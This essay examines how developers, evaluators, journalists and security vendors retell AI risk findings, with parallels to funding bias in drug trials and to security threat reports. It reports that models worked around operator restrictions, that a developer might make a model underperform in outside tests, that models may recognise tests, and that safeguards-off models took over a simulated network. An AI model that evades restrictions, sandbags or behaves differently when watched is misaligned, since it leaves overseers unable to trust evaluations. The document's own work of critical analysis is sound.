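# How commercial incentives shape public interpretation of frontier AI risk disclosures

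## Who publishes AI risk findings and who retells them

Companies that build advanced AI models publish findings about the harm those models could do, and so do the public institutes and private firms that test them. These risk disclosures might describe a model's ability to break into a computer network, its usefulness to someone making a biological weapon, or a time it worked around its operators' restrictions. Few people read the original documents, which can run to hundreds of pages. Most learn about the findings from company announcements, news stories, security firms' websites or newsletters, and almost everyone who publishes these has something to sell or an audience to keep.

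Retelling an AI risk finding can make it sound more alarming or more reassuring than it was. Governments write rules and firms buy defences based partly on what they believe frontier models can do, so an exaggerated finding can waste money and an understated one can leave a hospital or bank unprepared.

### What the original documents contain

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, describing its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card or model report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those blocks in Mythos, which vetted organisations can use.

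Many of the tests in a system card are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. The results come with hedged judgements. Anthropic concluded that this model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It held that view "with some uncertainty". It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". In a test of running influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic treats as a warning sign. The company called the result inconclusive because scores seemed to have reached the maximum the test could measure and the people the model tried to influence were simulated. A writer could quote these findings accurately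 in either a frightening article or a reassuring one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the company's longer argument about risk and lists, among its limitations, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The original documents also sometimes change after publication. Anthropic corrected an earlier published card, for Claude Mythos Preview, so that its account of an outside group's findings matched the newest version of that group's report. Anyone who had already quoted the old text would have had to notice the correction to update the quotation.

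Anthropic ran most of the Fable and Mythos tests itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They add that outside testing is only a partial cure, since developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. (Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the demand for assessments too.)

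An evaluator's report is narrower than a system card. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body founded in 2023 to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI. On December 1, 2026, it released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a technical report on three models from OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The models were told only to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

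### Why the conditions matter

Those scores depend on how AISI set up the test, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, an article for the news site Help Net Security. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no security staff monitored it, and no human or AI responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a company today. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

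Two of these conditions recur in nearly every case involving cyberattacks. "Safeguards off" means that the test measured only what the model is able to do, which may be far from what a customer can get it to do. Anthropic describes this as standard for cyber evaluations. This is reasonable, since someone might steal the model or find a way around its blocks, and testers want to know what would happen then. But Anthropic's own wording is a little loose. It describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in its system card's summary and "no safeguards" in its account of the tests. The first phrase may refer to the version customers get and the second to the version tested, but they leave quite different impressions.

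"No active defenders" means that nobody was there to interrupt the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which is a long time to go unnoticed in a company with staff on watch. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an earlier AISI test that also had no active defenders. The network in that test was weaker, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

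Some test conditions can make a result understate what a model can do. Zorz also reports that AISI thought better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could all have improved the Zero Energy scores. A reader who knows only about the conditions that helped the models will underestimate the risk.

### From the test to the share prospectus

A finding usually passes from the test to a full report, then to a summary or announcement, then to news stories. The developer's rivals comment on it, and security vendors put it on their sales pages. If the developer is selling shares, some version of it may also reach investors.

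AISI published a technical report and a blog summary, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and stated near the top of both that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, then wrote on X that the models "blew through" the institute's toughest tests. The next day the technology site The Next Web published *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The headline's most dramatic words came from de Zoete, and its five hours came from a single run of 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median time. Constantin puts "with safeguards off" directly under the headline and gives the median further down. Readers who saw only the headline got an accurate time that was much faster than typical, although the success rate was impressive in itself.

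Evaluators have their own interests. A public institute that finds large risks gets attention and an argument for its budget. It also needs developers to let it test unreleased models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A private evaluator may depend on developers for its fees. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such ties and to be paid in other ways.

Developers are the most complicated case. In its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. It warned that without safeguards Fable 5 could be misused to cause serious damage, said it had made Fable 5 "safe for general use", and gave the price. In a launch announcement, the danger also serves as evidence that the model is powerful, and the safeguards show that the company is being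 careful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) contains much the same mixture, with lower prices.

A developer can gain from an alarming reading of its findings. A model that can do serious harm can presumably do useful work too, and talk of danger can attract investors, justify selective access and support rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. A developer can also gain from a reassuring reading, because business customers and regulators want safe products, and a finding that crosses a threshold in the company's own safety policy can lead to extra safeguards or a later release. Developers probably have more incentive to overstate skills that customers pay for, such as finding flaws in software, and to understate misbehaviour by the model itself, which customers don't want. Developers may also sell security products. Anthropic mentions in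 its system card that Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities.

For a news outlet, alarm brings readers. So does a debunking, and an outlet that depends on company sources has some reason to go easy on them. Rivals have a choice to make. In The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the comparison flatters OpenAI only as long as the Mythos result sounds impressive, so a rival that has drawn level may be happy to leave an alarming reading alone. A rival with nothing comparable does better to call the result marketing, or the release reckless. (The Decoder, a news site, kept the condition that the network had no active defences in its key points.)

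Security vendors need buyers who feel exposed, and other firms also emphasise their readers' exposure. Anaconda, which sells Python programming tools, moved in two sentences from OpenAI's internal testing of Astra to what the model means "for every team running AI in production". Booz Allen, a consulting firm and large US government contractor, tested AI models as attackers for *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) and concluded that the country must accelerate "machine-speed" defence, which is the sort of work the firm does. But vendors cannot let the threat look unstoppable, or nobody would buy a defence, and a vendor whose product competes with Claude Security has a reason to call the models overrated. Some vendors are careful. Socket sells protection against supply chain attacks, yet the headline of Gooding's article for the company, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source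 Maintainers in Testing*, specifies that the attempts happened in testing.

A company that offers shares to the public has to describe its risks in a prospectus. Listing many dangers helps protect the company from later lawsuits and may also make its technology sound momentous. But the company also has to use the prospectus to persuade people that the business will grow, which gives it a reason to describe anything that could stop that growth calmly.

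Commentators are involved at every stage. Some earn their living from subscriptions, speaking fees or consulting, and they can build an audience through alarm or scepticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, does a little of both. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) introduces "the world's most powerful model" in the opening line and, in a later heading, accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about one of the risks. Critics of hype also have commercial incentives, because their readers and clients expect them to find exaggeration, and some of these critics sell advice on how to recognise it.

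### Six ways a finding changes

People often distort a document without saying anything false. Many do it by selective quotation, which means repeating a true part of the document without the part that limits or changes its meaning. Six changes are common. The examples are invented.

- Dropped condition: someone repeats a result without the circumstances that produced it. An institute reports that a model wrote working malware with its safeguards off, and a newspaper reports that the model writes working malware.
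- Missing base: someone repeats a count without the total it came from or the way it was counted. A company finds 40 dangerous replies in ten million conversations, and a columnist mentions only the 40.
- Test told as event: someone reports behaviour in a constructed test as if it had happened in ordinary use. A model playing an accountant in a made-up firm hides a loss, and a website reports that an AI accountant hid its employer's losses.
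- Best case told as typical: someone reports the strongest of many attempts as the usual one. A model cracks a password in four minutes once in fifty tries, and a broadcaster says that it needs four minutes.
- Limit quoted alone: someone repeats a caveat without the finding it qualifies, so that the finding looks empty. An evaluator writes that a model took over nine of ten test networks, none with a trained defender, and a commentator writes only that the model never faced a trained defender.
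- Product attached: someone offers a finding as the reason to buy something that the finding did not test. A study shows that a model writes convincing scam emails, and a company cites it to sell an email filter that the researchers never tried.

Most of these can make a finding seem either more or less alarming. Leaving out the total usually makes a count more frightening, but it can also make a percentage more reassuring. Anthropic reports that certain workarounds by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and a tiny share of a very large total can still be a lot of incidents. The choice of measure can also obscure the fact that a result is a best case. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges "at least once". It also reports that the model succeeded 39% of the time on the hard tasks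 of another suite and never on the hardest tier. A writer can therefore quote the report accurately to support either a high number or a low one.

Some tests are hard to separate from real events. Anthropic has disclosed cyber evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Calling these evaluations "only a test" would also be a distortion. Reporting standards such as STREAM, a proposed checklist for model reports, are meant to specify which test conditions a developer must state, but they cannot make anyone mention those conditions when retelling the findings.

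### Threat inflation, and what a motive can show

Threat inflation means raising concern about a threat beyond what a disinterested analysis would justify. Political scientists use the term for attempts by elites to do this, as in the American argument for invading Iraq, and writers on cybersecurity later borrowed it. The definition is hard to apply to AI models because a disinterested analysis is seldom available. The people who know most about a model tend to work for its developer or need the developer's cooperation. Often the best available check is to read the original document, including the conditions attached to its findings.

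A motive is a reason to make that check, but it does not show that a statement is false or that the speaker is insincere. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber risk. A model can reach that level by, for example, devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Constantin reports that AISI later judged that its own results supported the rating for both Astra models, although OpenAI stood to gain from looking powerful and a sceptic could have taken the company's statement as advertising.

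People can also mislead without meaning to. A headline writer, for example, may drop "with safeguards off" only to save space. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) study words such as "reasoning" and "hallucination", which have a narrow technical sense and a much richer everyday one. They argue that companies, researchers and journalists benefit from the richer sense and can retreat to the narrow one when challenged, and that this works even when nobody consciously intends to deceive.

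## Company funding and the results of drug trials

Funding bias is the tendency of research to favour the interests of whoever pays for it. Knowing a company's motive is little help in judging whether a particular statement is true, but with enough studies, researchers can group them by funder and check whether the results differ. Medical researchers have done this since the 1990s, mostly with drug trials, and they have the best measurements of the bias.

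### The Cochrane review

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues published in 2017 through Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

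Lundh and colleagues give their main results as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of one group with some outcome divided by the share of another group with the same outcome, so 1 means no difference. If 50 of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 company-sponsored trials did. The 95% interval is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, there may be no difference.

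| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Reached a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Had conclusions that agreed with their results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Had favourable findings on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Had satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

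The figure for agreement between results and conclusions matters most to people who read only summaries, because a sponsored study can report its results accurately and still draw a more favorable conclusion than they support. There is too little evidence on harms to draw a conclusion either way.

The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Reviewers of medical trials have a standard list of possible problems, such as doctors knowing which patients will get the new drug. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of that list and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. Reviewers apply these checks to one published trial at a time, so the checks cannot reveal that a company chose an easy question or left another trial unpublished.

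### How funding can change results

A company can shape the evidence before anyone collects data, by choosing which questions to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives two examples. Coca-Cola funded extensive research on inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Such research can be sound. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but people who hear a lot about it may worry less about cigarettes.

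The company can also choose what to test its product against. A drug looks better beside a placebo or a weak rival than beside the best existing treatment. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) suggest that the gap between industry and other research probably comes from such comparators and from favourable "spin" in the conclusions. In their sample of 600 trials, 279 of the 303 funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, as did 85 of the 106 funded by industry and other sources.

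Siena and colleagues express that difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which is easy to misread. The odds are the number of favourable trials divided by the number of unfavourable ones, or about 11.6 for the first group and 4 for the second. In percentage terms, 92% of trials in the first group were favourable, compared with 80% in the second, so it would be badly wrong to report that industry funding made a favourable result "three times as likely". The comparison group was also not independent of industry, and Siena and colleagues add that their results do not necessarily prove bias.

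Drugs appear more effective in trials that their makers fund. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) examines whether this is because companies fund better drugs, by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same rivals but had different sponsors. A drug still appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, for example, beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded and in one of the three with other funding. Differences in dose, trial length and patients did not explain the gap. Including unpublished trials explained most of it, because trials were more likely to be published when their results favored the sponsor's drug. The gap was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

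### Weaker and null results

The typical size of the effect is less certain than the Cochrane figures suggest. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, including Lundh, (2023) pooled studies covering 2,725 trials. The overall ratio of odds ratios was 0.95, where a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefit. The interval ran from 0.85 to 1.06, so they could not rule out that funding made no difference. In the studies that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial itself, the ratio was 0.88, an exaggeration of about 12%. An abstract for the Peer Review Congress gives a preliminary figure of 0.90 from a larger project.

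These numbers come from trials that other researchers had already grouped in meta-analyses because the trials addressed similar questions. This grouping probably removes some of the advantage a sponsor gets from choosing the question and the comparator, which may partly explain why the gap shrinks. Oostrom's larger figure comes from one branch of medicine, and many of the trials behind it took place before registration was common.

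The effect does not always appear. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* (Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues, 2013) examined 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibres meant to help digestion. The funding source made no significant difference to most outcomes or to the trials' overall conclusions, although it did to conclusions about weight gain. But only 11 of the trials clearly had non-industry funding, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

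### Surrogate endpoints and AI benchmarks

Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as blood sugar that stands in for what patients care about, like avoiding a heart attack. Surrogates are quicker to measure, but they can mislead. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a treatment that suppressed irregular heartbeats and was later found to increase deaths from them. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone won approval because it improved blood sugar. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that later evidence showed the drug did not improve cardiovascular risk and led to more hospital admissions for heart failure.

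Funding bias may also be greater in drug trials that use surrogate endpoints. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) analysed 509 trials from three leading medical journals. In drug trials with surrogate endpoints, the odds ratio for a good outcome on the new treatment, compared with the control group, was 4.10 when the funder was a for-profit company and 1.66 when it was a nonprofit. The study found no difference by funder in drug trials with clinical endpoints, such as death or stroke. For-profit trials did not use surrogates significantly more often. Companies may have chosen markers that their drugs were especially good at changing, but the analysis cannot show whether they did.

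Many AI safety findings rest on a similar substitute measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and its score often stands in for harm that the testers never measure. Kaur (2026), who works at the research lab of the security vendor APIsec, explicitly makes this comparison with surrogate endpoints in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, likewise warns that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm the model does.

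Two biology studies from February 2026 show how much results on a surrogate measure can differ from results on a measure closer to the real outcome. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered questions and did coding tasks on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose a little more than threefold.

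*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study of 153 beginners working in a laboratory. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had AI models without safety classifiers. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

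Only nine people finished the sequence, so the result doesn't show that AI is useless in a laboratory. It is compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three quarters. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the models dated from mid-2025, so they are well behind today's. Still, a writer could take an alarming number from the computer study or a reassuring one from the laboratory trial. Even the laboratory trial measured only a stand-in for real-world harm. Doctors eventually learned rosiglitazone's effects on the heart by following patients for years, but waiting for an attack would be an unacceptable way to check a biology benchmark.

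A reassuring benchmark result can also be weak evidence because the test used too few prompts. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and testers want to know which. They try 520 prompts and see no harmful answers. The chance of that is about 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so the result barely helps them decide. If the two rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would favour the lower rate by almost 14 to 1. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

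### Which way AI developers might lean

A drug company usually wants research to show that its product works and is safe. When funders want different results, the conclusions can differ to match. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) compared reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, while all four funded by the competing sugar and water industries reached unfavourable ones. Of the 23 reviews without known industry funding, 15 were favourable. The numbers are very small, but all eight industry-funded reviews reached conclusions that suited their funders.

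An AI developer can gain from either an alarming or a reassuring finding, so the drug literature gives reason to expect some distortion in risk disclosures but doesn't show which direction it would take. The direction could differ between a launch announcement and a safety assessment, or between two findings in the same system card. Opposite distortions could cancel out, so a large study might find no overall bias even if many individual findings were skewed. A security vendor that sponsors research on AI attacks, as one did for a paper on ransomware, has a simpler interest in an alarming result.

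Researchers who write about incentives in AI testing mostly worry that results will be too reassuring. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design their own safety tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch, and so look less hard for failures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the possibility that a developer would make a model underperform in an outside test of its abilities. Outside testers can also have conflicts of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses firms that sell training data to developers and also rank their models, which gives them a reason to design tests that suit their clients. Arguing from incentives is a sensible start, but these papers do not measure how often the incentives affect test results.

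There is some evidence on ordinary performance scores, where developers plainly want high numbers. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, where test conditions may have differed. They reran the rival models under one setup in only eight. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) covers embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Most of the published scores were higher than the median score across a range of plausible instructions. Developers may have reported the instruction that worked best, without meaning to mislead anyone. Both practices resemble things drug companies do, but neither paper is about risk findings.

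No published study appears to have compared the findings of AI safety tests according to who paid for them. The closest work measures industry's presence in AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examines industry ties in natural language processing research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry-funded AI papers increasingly cite one another.

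Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers for *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. About half had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and most of those papers did not disclose them. Papers with ties got roughly twice as much attention as those without. Ties were also more common in research on people sharing misinformation than in research on how platforms work, much as Coca-Cola funded research on exercise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had changed anyone's research or had funded people who already studied convenient topics, and they did not test whether the findings favoured the companies.

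Oostrom's method could probably work for AI. The developer, a rival and an independent institute would each need to run the same test on the same model, with the same safeguards and budget. Researchers would also need a record of the tests that developers ran but didn't publish, comparable to the registries and regulators' files where Oostrom could find many of the unpublished drug trials.

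## How security companies report threats

Security companies choose which cases to describe in their threat reports, and officials, journalists and academics rely on those reports because they often have no other source. Drug researchers now register many trials in advance, which makes unpublished ones easier to find, but security companies keep no public register of the attacks they investigate. Researchers were studying the distortions caused by this selective reporting well before AI hacking became a concern.

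### Claims without public evidence

*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) accused American officials, defence contractors and journalists of inflating the threat of cyberattacks. It compared the debate about cyberattacks to the one before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when officials and reporters seemed to confirm one another's claims. In September 2002 the New York Times reported, relying on anonymous officials, that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the story on television. Experts at the Department of Energy had concluded that the tubes were unsuitable for enrichment and were probably meant for rockets.

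Brito and Watkins saw a similar loop in reporting on the electricity grid. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported, again relying on anonymous intelligence officials, that foreign spies had penetrated the American grid. A few months later, the chair of a congressional subcommittee quoted the article at a hearing on the grid's security.

Some of the alarming claims used real but uninformative numbers. A widely cited commission on cybersecurity wrote in 2008 that the Defense Department's computers were "probed hundreds of thousands of times each day". A Pentagon official put the figure at 360 million, so the two sources were presumably counting different things. Brito and Watkins compare probing a network to trying doorknobs to see whether any are unlocked, so neither number measures how often someone got in.

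Other claims were wrong. In the bestselling book *Cyber War* (2010), the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake described an attack that kills thousands of Americans in fifteen minutes. Most of the evidence readers could check was about websites knocked offline by floods of traffic. Clarke and Knake also wrote that a computer worm contributed to the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, though an official investigation had already ruled that out. They blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil that investigators there traced to soot and dust on power line insulators.

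Many people stood to gain from alarm about cyberattacks. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other arms makers had opened cybersecurity divisions, and communities in 18 states competed to host the military's new Cyber Command. Mike McConnell, a former head of the National Security Agency who was by then a vice president at Booz Allen, warned in the Washington Post that power grids and water systems were in danger.

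The Cold War "missile gap" shows how wrong an estimate can be when the people making it have a stake in the answer. Around 1960, the parts of the American military that built and controlled long-range missiles estimated that the Soviet Union had between 500 and 1,000 of them. The CIA estimated 50. After John F. Kennedy became president, his defence secretary established within about three weeks that the United States was ahead.

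Nobody has been able to check the cyber claims as neatly. Brito and Watkins show that several prominent people made claims without public evidence, but they did not measure how common this was, and a claim without public evidence can still be true. They also had a position to defend, since they were arguing against new internet regulation, though they accept that the risks are "real and pressing". They treat Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, as the kind of evidence the public should ask for, because anyone with the skill can examine its code.

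In *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, a critic answered that the threat was real and growing. The critic wrote that if someone rattles your doorknob thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighbourhood, and that demanding hard numbers before paying for defences would be like demanding an exact count of foreign spies before funding the CIA. The critic also argued that any blackout that can happen by accident can also be caused deliberately. This is a fair argument that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how difficult or likely one is.

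Brito and Watkins said that the only verifiable attacks among the evidence in Clarke and Knake's book were DDOS attacks, which are floods of traffic. The critic also disputes the "claim that the only verifiable attacks are DDOS", citing attacks on water systems, but omits that Brito and Watkins were referring only to the book's evidence.

Brito and Watkins agree with the critic more than their titles suggest. The critic "reluctantly" accepts that large contractors were motivated by money, and both sides think officials classify too much. They mainly disagree about what to do when the evidence is secret. The critic would rely on experts, as governments do with espionage, while Brito and Watkins think Iraq showed the danger of doing so. A similar dispute arises when an AI developer describes a model that outsiders cannot test.

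### How one answer can add $10 billion

Estimates of what cybercrime costs can go wrong even when nobody is trying to sell anything. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain why. Researchers usually ask a sample of people how much they lost, take the average and multiply it by the population. If they survey 1,000 people in a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds this much to the total:

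$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

The researchers usually have no way to check the claim. It might be a lie, a typing error or a misunderstanding of the question.

Exaggerations and understatements don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero, while there is no limit on how large a loss someone can report. If a respondent who lost $500 reports nothing, the estimate falls by $100 million, but if the same respondent reports $50,000, it rises by $9.9 billion. It would take 99 people each hiding a $500 loss to offset that one exaggeration.

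In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission estimated the cost of identity theft at $15.6 billion, after discarding two of almost 5,000 survey responses that would have added $37.3 billion. Its estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so much of the apparent dip in 2006 may have come from discarding those two responses.

In surveys of cybercrime losses, the useful sample is much smaller than the number of respondents, because most of them have lost nothing. One survey of 4,000 people appears to have included about three phishing victims. Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer a survey about crime. If 1% of the population are victims and 1% are habitual liars, up to half of the reported cases could be invented.

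Surveys can also underestimate losses, because a few victims suffer most of them and a sample of 1,000 can easily miss all of those victims. The upward bias that Florêncio and Herley describe comes from false or mistaken answers, and it is strongest when true losses are rare and nobody checks the largest claims.

They suggest ignoring any survey that does not explain its method, or that gives the average loss without the median, the middle value. In one set of complaints to an American internet crime centre, the average loss was $5,580 and the median was $575, which means that a small number of people accounted for most of the money lost.

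A company can choose which estimate to repeat. Florêncio and Herley found public figures for cybercrime, given within about two years of each other, that ranged from $560 million, from a Cisco employee, to $1 trillion, from AT&T's head of security in testimony to the Senate. The two figures may not describe the same thing, since one was for losses and the other for criminals' revenues.

Surveys about AI attacks often ask for opinions instead of dollar amounts. This limits the effect of an extreme answer, since one respondent in 1,000 can move a percentage by only a tenth of a point. But respondents may not know the answer, because a victim often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. In *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI-based defences, 73% of respondents said that AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact on their organisation.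 This is better evidence of what people in the industry believe than of what attackers do.

### Threat reports as advertising

A company can mislead people by choosing which attacks to write about. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected the available public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. They found 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres.

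Companies give these reports away to promote what they sell, mainly protection services and fuller reports for subscribers. Customers find it hard to judge how well a security product works. Publishing a detailed account of a dramatic break-in shows that a company's staff are clever, and customers may conclude that the same people could protect them. A researcher at the security company Kaspersky described the intended result as a "PR-coup".

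Maschmeyer and colleagues used public statements, earlier research and an interview with one industry researcher to work out what makes an attack worth publicising:

- The attack used an unusual method, such as a software flaw that nobody had reported before.
- The victim was prominent, which to a security company mostly means the kind of organisation that could become a paying customer.
- The attacker was notorious, and ideally worked for a country that customers already regarded as an adversary.

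Attacks on civil society, such as activists, charities and journalists, usually rate poorly on at least two of these criteria, because the victims have little money and such weak defences that attackers can use cheap, familiar methods.

Only 82 of the 629 reports by security companies (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. Of those, 22 (4% of the total) made it their main subject, 30 gave it limited attention and 30 mentioned it in passing. Only eight company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular people. Over roughly the same period, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that the number of countries with signs of such spyware had grown from 12 to 51.

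Companies also concentrated on familiar enemies, blaming China, Russia or Iran for 35 of the 40 campaigns against civil society that they linked to a government. Independent researchers blamed those three countries for six campaigns and other governments, including Mexico and Ethiopia, for 11.

Of the 57 company reports on APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, only 15 mention civil society and only two make it a priority. (The paper says that 39 leave it out, but the correct number is 42.) Yet activists, journalists and similar people made up 36% of the targets in one of the group's campaigns, according to the security company SecureWorks. A share of targets and a share of reports are not directly comparable, but someone who read only the company reports could easily miss one of the group's main interests.

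In another case, the security company Trend Micro described a group as focusing on government, healthcare, transport and technology. The technical data at the end of its report included a web address that imitated a Tibetan news site, but Trend Micro did not discuss what this implied about the group's targets.

Maschmeyer and colleagues' counts match what commercial motives would produce, but they say that the data do not allow a causal analysis. Companies may not see many attacks on civil society, since activists rarely buy the products that would detect them. That would produce much the same gap even if no one decided to leave an attack out.

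The reports also can't be checked against a complete list of attacks, because none exists, so nobody knows what the right percentage would be. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the independent reports are not a neutral standard, because the centres that write them deliberately look for attacks on civil society. Deibert runs Citizen Lab, whose investigations supplied all three of the paper's case studies.

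### Exaggeration and selection

A reader can sometimes catch an exaggerated threat by checking the source, as Brito and Watkins did with the Brazilian blackout. Selective reporting is harder to catch, because every sentence in a report can be true. Maschmeyer and colleagues describe the companies' failures as "of omission rather than commission".

Suppose a company investigates 100 attacks and finds signs of AI in five. It publishes careful, accurate reports on only those five because they are new and interesting. A journalist who reads all five reports may conclude that attackers now routinely use AI. Checking the reports would not reveal the mistake, because the journalist would need to know about the other 95 attacks. Oostrom had the same problem when studying antidepressant trials, until she could include the unpublished ones.

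Selection can also make a threat look smaller, as it seems to have done with spyware, and it need not be deliberate.

Reading several companies' reports may only partly make up for the gaps in any one of them. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites work by Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to the paid services of two leading vendors. The vendors' information on the attackers they tracked overlapped by only 2.5% to 4%. A second vendor would add a lot of new information, but if both sell to the same kinds of customer, they may well miss the same kinds of victim.

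### Counting attacks that use AI

Nobody appears to have repeated Maschmeyer's study with reports about AI attacks. The closest studies look for signs that criminals use AI and compare the results with the general impression vendors have created.

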